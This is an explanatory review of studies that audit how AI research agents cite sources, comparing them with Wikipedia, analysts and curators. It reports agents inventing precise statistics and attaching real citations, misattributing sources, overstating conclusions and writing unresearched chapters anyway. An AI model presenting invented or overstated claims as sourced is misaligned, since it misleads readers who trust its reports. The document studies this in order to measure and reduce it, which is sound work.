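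Genes also suited PaperQA2 as a subject because almost everything known about them is in journal papers, which have standard formats, abstracts and permanent identifiers. FutureHouse had access to the full text of many papers that the public cannot read. It released PaperQA2's code but could not share that access, so outsiders who run the program will get less thorough results. An article on a medieval bishop would depend on books that are not in any such collection of papers. In Wiki Live Challenge, agents did especially badly on history.

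The error rate depends heavily on how one counts. Rodriques reported in December 2023 that an earlier WikiCrow, which drafted 15,616 gene articles, made incorrect statements about 9% of the time. The improved 2024 version had an error rate of 13.5%, but the program had not got worse. The earlier test looked only at single sentences with one source and had no outside graders. In 2024, FutureHouse said in its *PaperQA2* announcement that the earlier articles had been less accurate on average than Wikipedia's.

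### Successors in 2025 and 2026

WikiCrow's models are now several generations old. Some of its developers moved to Edison Scientific, which sells the successor to PaperQA2. In *Introducing PaperQA3*, White, Braza and colleagues (2026) report gains of 15 to 45 points on sets of test questions. Unlike PaperQA2, the new agent can read figures. It also checks whether a paper has been retracted. White and colleagues published no new comparison with Wikipedia.

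Edison's larger system, Kosmos, analyses data as well as reading papers. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to confirm or refute 102 statements from three of its reports. The scientists confirmed 82.1% of the statements drawn from the literature but only 57.9% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation. They did not see Kosmos's citations and had to find their own evidence, so these figures measure whether the statements were true, not whether the cited sources supported them. The study also had no human-written text for comparison. The low score for interpretations is still relevant to an encyclopedia, because on Wikipedia they would be original research.

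*Affinage* (Di Bernardo and Cheeseman, 2026), the nearest successor to WikiCrow, came from two researchers at the Whitehead Institute, a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It produced records for 19,293 human genes at an average cost of 13 cents each. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the abstracts of papers about a gene and notes only findings that rest on a direct experiment. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a short account from these notes alone, citing each finding by its number in the list. Ordinary software then replaces the number with the paper's identifier, so the model has little opportunity to invent a reference. In 66 records, however, it wrote out an identifier itself, and the identifier did not match any paper it had been given.

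Newer models are also better at writing nothing about a gene when the literature describes no mechanism for it. The test set included 20 such genes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an account for 19 of them, and the three later versions of Opus each did so for one.

A language model produced Affinage's headline scores, which look far better than WikiCrow's. Prometheus, a model made for grading text, judged 97.95% of 97,111 claims to be supported by the abstracts. On a test set of 100 genes, the researchers checked by hand every claim Prometheus had flagged and found one real error among the 388 claims (0.26%). They didn't check the claims it had passed, so any errors it missed remain.

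Prometheus also compared Affinage's accounts with those that staff write by hand for UniProt, the main public database of proteins. Affinage won 99.1% of the comparisons that had a winner. The test was unfair to UniProt because the judge had to decide which account the retrieved abstracts supported better. Affinage had written its accounts from those abstracts, while UniProt's staff may have used other papers or parts of papers that the judge never saw.

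Human ratings vary a lot with who the raters are. Green, Ribas and colleagues (2025), in *LitSumm*, generated cited summaries for thousands of RNA molecules that do not code for proteins. Four of the co-authors rated a sample of 50, and the paper reports that 94% were good or excellent. The only professional database curator among the four rated 9 of the 50 inadequate. In *Application of Large Language Models for Annotating Genes into Reactome Pathways*, curators at Reactome, a database of processes in the cell, tried a model on 19 genes they were already working on and found the output good or acceptable for 11. No paper supported some of the interactions the model proposed. Neither group compared the model's text with a human-written equivalent.

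OpenScholar is a system that answers scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers. Nature Asia (2026) reports that experts found its answers more helpful than those written by other experts in roughly 50% to 70% of cases. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives average lengths of 706 and 1,447 words for the system's two versions, compared with 424 for the human answers. The study attributed the preference mainly to breadth and depth, which are easier to provide in a longer answer.

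### How often Wikipedia's own citations hold up

In the WikiCrow study, Wikipedia's citations supported 71.2% of cited statements. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar figure from a much larger sample of 1,485 articles about people of varying fame.

Editors often leave an article's opening section, or lead, without citations because it summarises the body, which should contain the same information with its sources. Walden's group therefore checked whether the body supported each claim in the lead. For claims in the body, they checked whether the cited source supported them, and looked only at sentences that cited a page anyone can read online.

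GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split the sentences into single-fact claims, about 49,000 from leads and 98,500 from bodies. For each claim, the model picked up to three sentences as the best evidence and gave a score from -1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported). Walden and colleagues count a score of zero or less as unsupported.

By this measure, 19.3% of lead claims had no support in the body, and 26.5% of body claims had no support in their cited sources. Many of the unsupported lead claims were dates and places of birth or death that the article gave nowhere else. These may well be right, but the reader has no source for them.

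The researchers also tried to trace claims in the lead to the supporting sentence in the body, and from there to its source. They could not do this for 82% of the claims because the supporting sentences had no citation they could follow. To check such a claim, a reader has to find the right paragraph in the body and work out which of its citations, if any, covers the sentence.

These figures have a wide margin of uncertainty because people often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Three of the authors first annotated 160 body claims by hand, two people to a claim, and their agreement was only moderate (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o-mini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, which justifies using the model at scale.

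Some of the claims that look unsupported probably do have support that the study missed. Many biographies rely on printed books and paywalled articles, which the researchers could not read. If a sentence cites both a book and a website, and only the book contains the fact, the claim would look unsupported. A citation at the end of a paragraph can also cover earlier sentences. However, the researchers suspect that the support rate would be even lower if they had counted sentences that needed a citation and had none.

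The 73.5% support rate for biographies and the 71.2% rate for gene articles measure different things. Walden's group scored single facts, while FutureHouse's graders failed a statement if any sentence in it lacked support. If each gene statement contained three facts, and each fact had a 90% chance of being supported, only about 73% of the statements would pass. Wikipedia's gene articles might therefore do considerably better than its biographies if both were scored fact by fact.

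The best system in Wiki Live Challenge had support for 67.60% of its statements, counting uncited statements as failures. On a similar count, 61.5% of Wikipedia's statements about genes passed. The agents' score is therefore closer to ordinary human work than it looks. These figures do not show that the agents did better than Wikipedia, because the agents wrote about many subjects besides genes and also lost points for pages the checking program could not open.

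Neither study gives a separate rate for Good Articles or Featured Articles. Those articles should do better because reviewers have read them with sourcing in mind, though even Featured Articles contain errors.

### What a fair comparison would need

A new study could keep most of FutureHouse's design, including sound features such as shuffled statements, uniform references, outside graders and a fixed order of work. It should draw statements from both ordinary Wikipedia pages and Good Articles and report the results separately, because an editor deciding whether to accept a machine-written draft needs a different baseline from a reader who has no article. It should also include subjects such as history, where much of the evidence is in books.

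Both sets of articles would have to go through the same procedure for splitting text into claims and deciding which claims a citation covers. Graders would need the complete sources, including paywalled ones. When a body claim in the biographies needed more than one sentence of evidence, those sentences were 8.7 sentences apart on average, so a short extract would often miss part of the evidence. If graders could not get a source, the study should drop the claim and report how many claims it dropped from each set. FutureHouse's graders marked a reassuringly similar number of statements as not applicable, 18 from WikiCrow and 17 from Wikipedia.

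Graders should also score more than whether sources support each statement. Without a score for coverage, an agent can win by writing safe generalities. OpenScholar's results suggest that graders should compare texts of similar length. After grading, the graders could guess which statements a machine wrote. If they guess right much more often than chance, the test was not really blind.

To reliably detect a five-point difference, such as between support rates of 85% and 90%, a study would need about 700 machine-written and 700 human-written cited claims, more than FutureHouse had. With two graders per claim at FutureHouse's basic rate of $10 per grading, the grading would cost about $28,000.

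## Audits of the citations in agents' reports

FutureHouse's biologists checked a few hundred statements about human genes. Most other audits of research agents, including Wiki Live Challenge, use software for the checking, which lets them cover any subject and thousands of citations. The citation support rates from these audits range from 17% to more than 90%, partly because the agents differ in quality and partly because the studies count differently. Changing the counting rule can change a rate as much as changing the agent.

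### Good links, weak support

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC published *Cited but Not Verified*, an audit of 14 models. They ran each model as a research agent with web search, on questions from two public benchmarks, and told the agents to cite in a fixed format. The newest models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their makers have since replaced.

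An ordinary program, not a language model, extracts the citations, so no model can skip or reword a claim at this stage. The program uses the report's formatting to find links, footnotes and numbered references, splits the text into sentences, and pairs each sentence with every address it cites. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. However, a sentence with four facts stays a single item, which passes or fails as a whole.

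Each pair then goes through three tests:

- Does the link work? The address must return readable content. Missing pages, paywalls, blocked visits and timeouts all fail.
- Is the page relevant? A model judge reads the claim and up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether they concern the same topic.
- Does the page support the claim? A model judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The sentence fails if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves the matter uncertain.

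If an article on the imaginary Ostrel Viaduct named the designer and cited the heritage register, which doesn't list a designer, the citation would pass the first two tests but fail the third. Many real citations failed in the same way. The table gives percentages for nine of the 14 models.

| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
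| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

All 11 commercial models cited working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but the cited pages supported the models' claims 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will therefore usually be reassured, even though for most of these models the page fails to support the sentence about half the time. The three open models often produced no usable citations, and Pixtral Large produced a cited report for only 16.7% of its questions.

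Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11.1 points below GPT-5.2. Some of this may be chance, because each model seems to have answered about 30 of the 130 questions, given that every success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the support test after reviewing 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, but they do not report how often the judge and the reviewers agreed.

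### Searching more and reading more

To test whether more searching gives an agent better evidence to cite, Onweller's group gave two models different limits on tool calls (searches and other actions) and measured the support rate at each limit.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, % supported | Claude Opus 4.6, % supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
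| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The paper reports an average fall of about 42 percentage points, which it writes as "42%". GPT-5.4 lost 62 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22, so the average is not close to either result. Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The paper attributes the fall to information overload, in which a model with more sources still finds relevant pages but mixes up which page contained which fact.

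That is plausible, but the experiment is reported without the number of questions or citations at each limit, and some of the percentages could come from very small counts. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls could be 11 citations out of 14, and its true rate could then be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. Its steepest decline starts from that score. The last score, 16.7%, is probably based on at least 120 citations, though these may come from a handful of reports.

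The search experiment's results also fit poorly with those of the main test. In the main test, the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 had a support rate of 47.7%. In the search experiment, its support rate was lower than that at every limit above two calls.

The scoring may also penalise thorough research. The program tests a sentence against each of its cited pages separately. For example, an agent might write that the viaduct opened in 1887 and partly collapsed in 1904, and cite one page for each date. A reader would call the sentence well sourced, but a judge requiring each page to support the whole sentence would fail both citations. An agent that reads more pages probably writes more sentences of this kind. It probably also writes longer, more specific reports, while an agent with two calls can only repeat the main points of the first pages it finds. Because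 the length and content of the reports changed along with the amount of searching, the experiment can't isolate the effect of searching on accuracy.

*MagTrace*, a November 2026 paper on magnetic materials, points the other way. Its measure of citation integrity requires a cited paper to exist, be eligible and support the claim. A model answering from memory scored 0.425, a system that searched once scored 0.812, and a full agent scored 0.867. But among cited papers whose abstracts the judge could read, 17% contradicted the claim when the model worked from memory, 5% after a single search and 7% with the full agent. The task was much narrower than writing a report, because the agent collects one type of fact about each material and so has less to mix up.

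Tool calls are also a poor measure of how much an agent reads. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined which cited pages two newer models had opened while writing 65 reports each. GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 95 of 496 (19%) and Claude Sonnet 5 34 of 1,458 (2%). For about two thirds of the reports, the model opened no cited page. Luna worked almost entirely from the extracts in its search results, which were typically 585 characters long. An agent can make 150 searches this way and see only extracts, while the qualifications are usually further down the page.

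The paper uses "smoothing" for claims that are firmer or broader than the evidence behind them. To measure it, software picks out a report's main conclusions and searches all the cited documents twice for each one, first for supporting evidence and then for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (misleading or unfounded), and Singha Roy's group treats 3 or more as materially misleading. On one set of questions, 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 29% from Luna, 52% from Claude Opus 5.5, 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

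These shares are probably too high. A human annotator using the same scale gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had rated that high. Still, ordinary citation audits miss this problem. For example, an agent might write that the viaduct's collapse ended goods traffic in the valley, citing a page that records the end of goods trains on that line. Each fact might be correct, while another cited page mentions a second line that stayed open.

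The same team then gave the models the full text of every document they had cited and switched off web search. They also tested instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, both with and without the documents. The documents reduced the share of materially misleading conclusions more when the models also had the instructions. For Luna, the share fell from 29% to 26% with the instructions alone, 23% with the documents alone and 12% with both. For Sonnet 5, it fell from 61% to 44%, 51% and 25%, respectively.

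*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026) examines how models describe earlier research on a question. Three models with live search overstated how close earlier work was, presenting as near matches between 18% and 24% of the more distant papers they cited. In another test, the researchers supplied the papers directly to six systems, and independent checks still rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match.

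### Financial reports

In April 2026 a team at JPMorganChase published *Deep FinResearch Bench*, an audit of investment research (Haque, Papadimitriou et al., 2026). The team collected 100 reports on 25 large American companies by analysts at two firms, which it calls A and B. It then had four agents write reports on the same companies in each firm's format. The agents were 2025 versions of OpenAI's, running on o3, Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's on Grok 4 and Perplexity's on its Sonar model.

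GPT-5 split each report into about 19 to 30 single claims. GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the text of the cited page, and if the software could not extract the text, GPT-4o searched the web for the source. The audit classed each claim as supported, unsupported or unverifiable. A claim was unverifiable if its link was too general, kept changing or would not open. The figures are average percentages.

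| Agent | Firm A format: supported | Unsupported | Unverifiable | Firm B format: supported | Unsupported | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 83.0 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Perplexity | 75.6 | 18.5 | 5.9 | 81.0 | 17.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 69.6 | 17.3 | 13.1 | 45.0 | 11.7 | 43.3 |
| Grok | 53.2 | 34.1 | 12.7 | 40.6 | 45.7 | 13.7 |

Haque and colleagues write in their discussion that readers cannot verify 10% to 20% of the claims from the citations provided. That range describes OpenAI's agent, but in the paper's tables the share runs from 14% to 59% across all the agents.

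Claims containing numbers were supported less often than descriptive claims in seven of the eight comparisons. This is a bad sign for encyclopedia articles, which depend heavily on dates and quantities.

In one example, a report stated that a British regulator had closed its investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the regulator's own page gave 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for a company takeover, about $35 billion, but cited a press release at a web address that, judging by a web archive, had never existed. A third gave Amazon's number of shares correctly but cited a page that did not mention it. A fact-checker who searched the whole web would have passed the second and third claims, because both were true.

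The team also tried to check the analysts' reports, but these mostly lack citations, so GPT-5.2 searched the web for evidence on each claim. For firm A, it found support for 75.9% of claims, could not verify 19.4% and marked 4.7% as errors, some of which were only rounding differences or conflicts between sources. These figures do not show that the analysts were less careful than OpenAI's agent, because the analysts' claims were checked against the public web, which may not cover what an analyst knows, while the agent's claims were checked against pages it had chosen itself.

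### Tests of models from mid-2026

Two studies from November 2026 cover the newest models in these audits. Neither includes a citation support rate, but both separate faults that a single rate would combine.

For *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) ran tests in July and August 2026 using literature they already knew. Schultz had published a review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe.

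Five tools first searched for the articles. The best, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 found 15. When the researchers logged in to their university library, Codex found 82 and Claude Code found 79. Much of what looked like poor research was therefore lack of access, which also limits any audit that cannot open subscription journals.

Three tools then received all 102 articles and had to fill in a database with a quotation and a page number for each. A program compared the quotations with the articles. Codex gave 100 quotations, all word for word and on the right page. Claude Code gave 101, also all word for word, but three had the wrong page number. Google's NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations, and only 42 of the other 94 were on the page it named.

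The tools could quote an article exactly and still misjudge how much it discussed the plume. Of the 84 articles that mention the plume only in passing, the tools classed between 40% and 79% as discussing it substantially.

The same three tools wrote literature syntheses, which two experts graded without knowing which tool had written each one. Average grades for accuracy ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5. For insight, one expert gave all three tools between 2.3 and 2.5, and the other gave higher scores. Al Kalbani's team found no invented references in the syntheses or in the five searches they scored, though NotebookLM attributed to one article a sentence from a referee's comment on its manuscript.

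The experts also found errors that a citation audit would miss. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the 102 articles describe it that way, so a checker could find support for the claim, but the plume was originally defined as warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tools also overstated agreement among researchers, and one claimed "absolute consensus" although the prompt prohibited such claims without evidence. The study ran each tool once, on one topic, with one prompt, so its ranking of the tools is weak evidence of how they compare in general.

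The other November study, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is a benchmark of reports on general subjects. It collects 360 reports from nine systems, including OpenAI's research agent running GPT-6, Anthropic's running Claude Opus 5 and Google's running Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of the reports date from September 2026.

When a judgment about a report depends on a doubtful claim, a model checks the claim and returns two verdicts. The citation verdict depends only on the sources the report cites, while the factual verdict may use other evidence as well. Under another prompt, the model may search further on the factual question but may not change the citation verdict as a result. This scheme would easily classify the takeover price and the number of Amazon shares in the financial reports, since a true claim with a useless citation would pass the factual test and fail the citation test.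 The scheme also treats a page the software cannot open as missing evidence, not as a contradiction.

In one case, Gemini's report described a method of removing alcohol from wine and gave its operating temperatures, but the study it cited was about a different method. The cited page was real and on the right subject, so a reader could only find the mistake by comparing the two methods.

Wu and colleagues check only claims that could affect a judgment, so they cannot give the share of all claims that have support. Their evidence score, out of 100, combines the quality of the sources with how well the sources support the report. GPT-6 scored 86.1, Claude Opus 5 69.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 46.1.

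These scores are useful for ranking, with some caution. A person compared 80 pairs of reports, and the automatic method matched that person's overall preference 86% of the time, but their preference on evidence only 59% of the time, the lowest of the five qualities. Adding the source checks did not change the overall agreement. Wu's group also found that the checking model sometimes misread a source or marked a report down because a page would not open.

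### Why the published rates disagree

The same products score very differently from one audit to another. DeepResearch Bench, a general benchmark from 2025, gave Perplexity's agent 90.2% for citation accuracy and OpenAI's 78.0%. OpenAI's agent was ahead in both formats on the financial reports, and on Wiki Live Challenge it scored 57.44% to Perplexity's 28.27%. Much of the difference comes from the rules for counting, though companies also update their agents and some subjects are harder to source.

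Suppose the article on the Ostrel Viaduct contains 100 factual sentences. An auditor finds that the cited page fully supports 48 of them, partly supports 12 and does not support 8. For another 12, the cited page will not open. The last 20 have no citation. Three auditors could report these results:

| Rule | Calculation | Support rate |
|---|---|---|
| Partial support counts; leave out unreadable pages and uncited sentences | 60 of 68 | 88% |
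| Only full support counts; unreadable pages fail; leave out uncited sentences | 48 of 80 | 60% |
| Only full support counts; unreadable pages and uncited sentences fail | 48 of 100 | 48% |

None of the three is wrong. The 88% rate is a fair estimate for a reader who opens a working citation and accepts rough support. The 48% rate is closer to what an editor who needs a sound source for every sentence would find.

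Counting claims instead of sentences also changes the results. If every sentence contained two claims, and the cited page supported one of the two in each partly supported sentence, the 60% rate would rise to 67.5% (108 of 160 claims). Haque's team counted single claims, which gave the financial agents an easier test in this respect than Onweller's team gave by counting whole sentences.

Published studies differ on partial support as much as the imaginary auditors do. *InsightRAG* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for three verdicts, but its published rate combines full and partial support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is looser still and accepts an extract if it supports some key points of the statement. *Dr.Credit* (2026) has the judge split a claim into its factual parts and look for direct support for each one, with no credit for merely covering the same topic. It also tests whether several cited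 pages support a claim jointly, which would give the two-date sentence about the viaduct full marks.

Joint support matters because agents often attach the right source to the wrong sentence. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of claims had support from a page cited elsewhere in the same answer. Others had support only from a search result the agent never cited. An auditor who checks only the nearest citation would call all of these claims unsupported.

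An auditor has to decide whether a citation also covers nearby sentences that have none. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measures the share of clinical claims that have a supporting quotation attached, under several rules for how far the quotation can be from the claim. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share rose from 47.7% under the narrowest rule to 86.3% under the widest, with no change to the text. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 62.9% to 78.8%. The rule hardly mattered for most of the other models, because they cited almost everything. Claude Opus 5 went from 97.9% to 98.3%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 100% throughout. Wikipedia articles, where one citation can cover a paragraph, would be much more sensitive to the rule.

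An audit that leaves out uncited sentences can also miss damage to a report. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), researchers asked agents to revise their reports and counted all claims, cited claims and supported claims separately. After a round of self-criticism, 68% of the reports from Perplexity's agent had no citations left. A support rate based only on cited claims is undefined for such a report, and if the auditor leaves the report out of the average, the agent's score may not fall.

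Unreadable pages had a large effect on the financial audit. Gemini's support rate in firm B's format was 45.0% when the total included the 43.3% of claims that the software could not verify. Leaving those claims out raises the rate to about 79%, close to the 88% that OpenAI's agent gets under the same rule. Grok's rate rises only from 40.6% to 47%, because most of its failures were claims that the cited page did not support. An editor would need to find better links for Gemini's report and check the facts in Grok's.

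An audit's results also depend on the judge and how much of each source it reads. The judge in *InsightRAG* receives the full text of each paper, but the judge in *MagTrace* sees only the abstract, so a claim may look unsupported when the evidence for it is later in the paper. Human judges also disagree with each other. The two annotators in the smoothing study gave the same score to only 58% of the claims, although their scores were within one point of each other on 96%. Readers can compare agents within one audit with some confidence, because the rules and the judge were the same for every agent. To compare rates from different audits, they need to know how many claims in each audit had full, partial or no support, how many had unreadable sources, and how many had no citation.

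## Where in the process unsupported claims arise

An audit of a finished report can show that a cited page does not support a sentence, but not why. The agent may have misread the page, left a qualification out of its notes or attached the wrong link at the end. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the agent's trace, a log of its searches, the pages it received, its notes and its drafts.

### Tracing an error back to its stage

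*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the condensed text, and a lead agent produces the final report from the notes. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the report before the lead agent edits it.

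The method tests each agent only against the material that agent received. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, takes one sentence from the agent's output, looks for supporting passages in its input and compares the citations. It can find four faults:

- the input does not fully support the sentence;
- the input supports it, but the supporting passage has no citation;
- the supporting passage has a citation, and the agent left it out;
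- the agent kept some of the citations the sentence needs, but not all.

A sentence counts as invented only if the input does not fully support it. Otherwise, the error is a missing or wrong citation.

The method traces a faulty sentence in the final report backward, starting with the lead agent. If the lead agent reproduced its notes and their citations correctly, the method next checks the agent that wrote the relevant note, and so on until it finds a fault or reaches a web page.

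Human annotators did the same sorting on 50 sentences from AI-Q, comparing each with the material its writer had received. Two people labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The method's labels matched the annotators' for 76% of the sentences.

The table gives results from 20 questions as percentages. The middle column covers sentences sampled from each agent's output, whether or not their content reached the report.

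| Agent | Sampled sentences with a fault | Share of the final report's errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q: lead agent | 30.9 | 84.7 |
| AI-Q: researchers | 70.8 | 14.8 |
| AI-Q: search summaries, several pages each | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| MS-Agent: lead agent | 16.8 | 52.6 |
| MS-Agent: reporter | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| MS-Agent: researchers | 46.6 | 0 |
| MS-Agent: page summaries, one page each | 0.9 | 0 |
| TrajectoryKit: lead agent | 92.5 | 100 |
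| TrajectoryKit: researchers | 50.0 | 0 |
| TrajectoryKit: page summaries, one page each | 14.9 | 0 |

AI-Q's lead agent made fewer mistakes than its researcher agents but introduced most of the errors in the final report. About 70% of its errors in the report were citation faults. In one case, a researcher agent's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for Warren Buffett's policy of keeping most major holdings, but the lead agent dropped the citation when it paraphrased the note. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal note numbers, which mean nothing to a reader.

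TrajectoryKit failed differently, with inventions accounting for 95% of its final errors. Its lead agent repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented. TrajectoryKit runs a small model, gpt-oss-20b, at every stage, while the other two systems use GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 for their lead agents. Hirsch and colleagues think model strength explains the difference, but they did not test this by swapping models within one system.

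The method probably attributes too many faults to lead agents because it traces claims backward and stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the lead agent then drops the citation, the method attributes the fault to the lead agent without checking the researcher's note. The 14.8% for AI-Q's researchers is therefore probably too low.

Hirsch's group also tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the lead agent only raw extracts from the pages the researchers cited, without the researchers' notes. The other added the instruction "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations". Cited sources had supported 64.5% of the sentences that needed a citation, and each change raised this to almost 70%, with no loss of quality. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so part of the gain may be chance. After the added instruction, uncited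 sentences fell from 48% to 13% of the lead agent's errors, while incomplete citations and reliance on uncited notes made up a larger share.

### Failures in a thousand reports

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO, 2025) introduced FINDER, a benchmark of 100 research tasks that are longer, more demanding versions of those in DeepResearch Bench. OpenAI's o3 agent had the best citation accuracy, with cited pages supporting 65.98% of the statements linked to them. Google's agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 57.09%.

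The team then classified what had gone wrong in about 1,000 reports. Five language models proposed labels, and experts helped reduce these to 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, including planning | 28.14% | Shallow analysis (11.09%) |
| Retrieval | 33.10% | Gathering too little outside information (16.30%) |
| Writing | 38.76% | Fabrication (18.95%) |

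These are shares of all failures in the reports, including repetition and unsuitable tone, so they do not show that 39% of unsupported claims arise in writing. The failures most directly related to sourcing are fabrication, thin research and failure to verify sources (8.72%), which together make up about 44% of the total. The OPPO team assigned failures to stages by type, without tracing each one to its origin, so a made-up figure counts as a writing failure even if a failed search led to it. The team did find that fabrication and thin research were correlated.

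FINDER's prompts may also encourage fabrication. Some call for user interviews, statistical models or a research paper with its own methods and results, which an agent with a search tool cannot honestly supply. Encyclopedia articles need none of these, so fabrication may be less common in them.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined traces from six agents, five of them commercial. They split the traces into single claims and, when a cited page did not support a claim, searched everything else the agent had retrieved. They called the claim misattributed if another retrieved page supported it and fabricated if none did. Between 10% and 15% of claims were fabricated, and between 7% and 21% were misattributed. For Google's agent, both rates were about 11%, so citing the right pages from those it had already retrieved would have fixed about half of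 its unsupported claims.

These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers chose 100 tasks that tend to cause errors. In the Google and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that later errors depended on came in the first third of the work. The agents also used evidence from early searches much more than evidence from later ones, even when the later pages were more relevant. A developer who can run only one check during the work should therefore probably run it early.

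### What happens in the notes

A claim can lose its qualification when an agent condenses a page, as with the date the Ostrel Viaduct opened to goods trains. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Peters and Chin-Yee of about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. In that test, models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise.

The study's examples come from finished reports. In one, an agent advised that learning systems should protect old knowledge with soft limits and never freeze it permanently, although its sources contained evidence that freezing works. When the model was given the full documents and told to match its claims to the evidence, it recommended either method. The study measures how often qualifications are missing from reports, but not whether they were lost during note-taking or during the final writing.

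In Hirsch's results, agents that summarised one page at a time made faults in 0.9% and 14.9% of sentences, compared with 62.0% for the AI-Q summaries, which covered several pages. Summarising pages separately may be an easy way to reduce faults, but the number of pages may not be the only cause of the difference, because a commercial search service wrote the AI-Q summaries with its own model.

Later agents can pass on an error in the notes without making any mistake themselves. In AI-Q, a search summary included a claim that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA and allied countries, which none of the retrieved pages mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim with links to two real articles, and the lead agent put a milder version in the report. In another case, a researcher invented commands for a Google cloud service and cited the real documentation. The lead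 agent replaced the commands with a vague statement, which is harder to recognise as false. Giving the writer the original passages along with the notes would at least give it a chance to notice such errors.

Merging sources can produce an unsupported claim even when each part of the sentence is sound. Singha Roy's group found a report claiming that three techniques for making language models cheaper to run would together prevent delays even in the largest models. The evidence showed that each technique could help in some settings, but nobody had tested the combination. Similarly, if one page dates a quarry's closure to 1958 and another dates the viaduct's closure to 1959, an agent might write that the viaduct closed because the quarry did, which would be original research on Wikipedia.

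The group describes such merging as a recurring pattern but gives no count. It also noticed more overstatement when a question asked for an overview of a topic, which is what an encyclopedia article provides. A sensible rule for the writer is to join two facts only if a source joins them, though none of these experiments tested that rule by itself.

### Gaps filled from memory

When the notes lack something the report needs, the model may supply it from training. AI-Q's lead agent, for example, wrote that a Japanese study had found consumers willing to pay for safer food, and drew a conclusion about the value of food sales. Its notes did not support parts of that sentence, though the cited paper discusses some of those parts. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model had learned about the paper in training. Claims recalled this way can be correct, and readers can verify them if the cited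 page contains them.

Agents fill some other gaps with invented facts. In a FINDER report on the investor Duan Yongping, the model Kimi K2 stated that his family fund had an "audited" annual return of 30.2% from 2003 to 2023. Such figures for a private investor are generally not public, and the OPPO team concluded that the model had probably made the number up.

Unsupported claims can start with the agent's plan. Perplexity's agent had to review 20 years of research on preventing rust in steel and planned 11 chapters, some of which needed data from publication databases. It could not access the databases but wrote the chapters anyway. An agent that can drop a section or mark it as unresearched has less reason to invent content.

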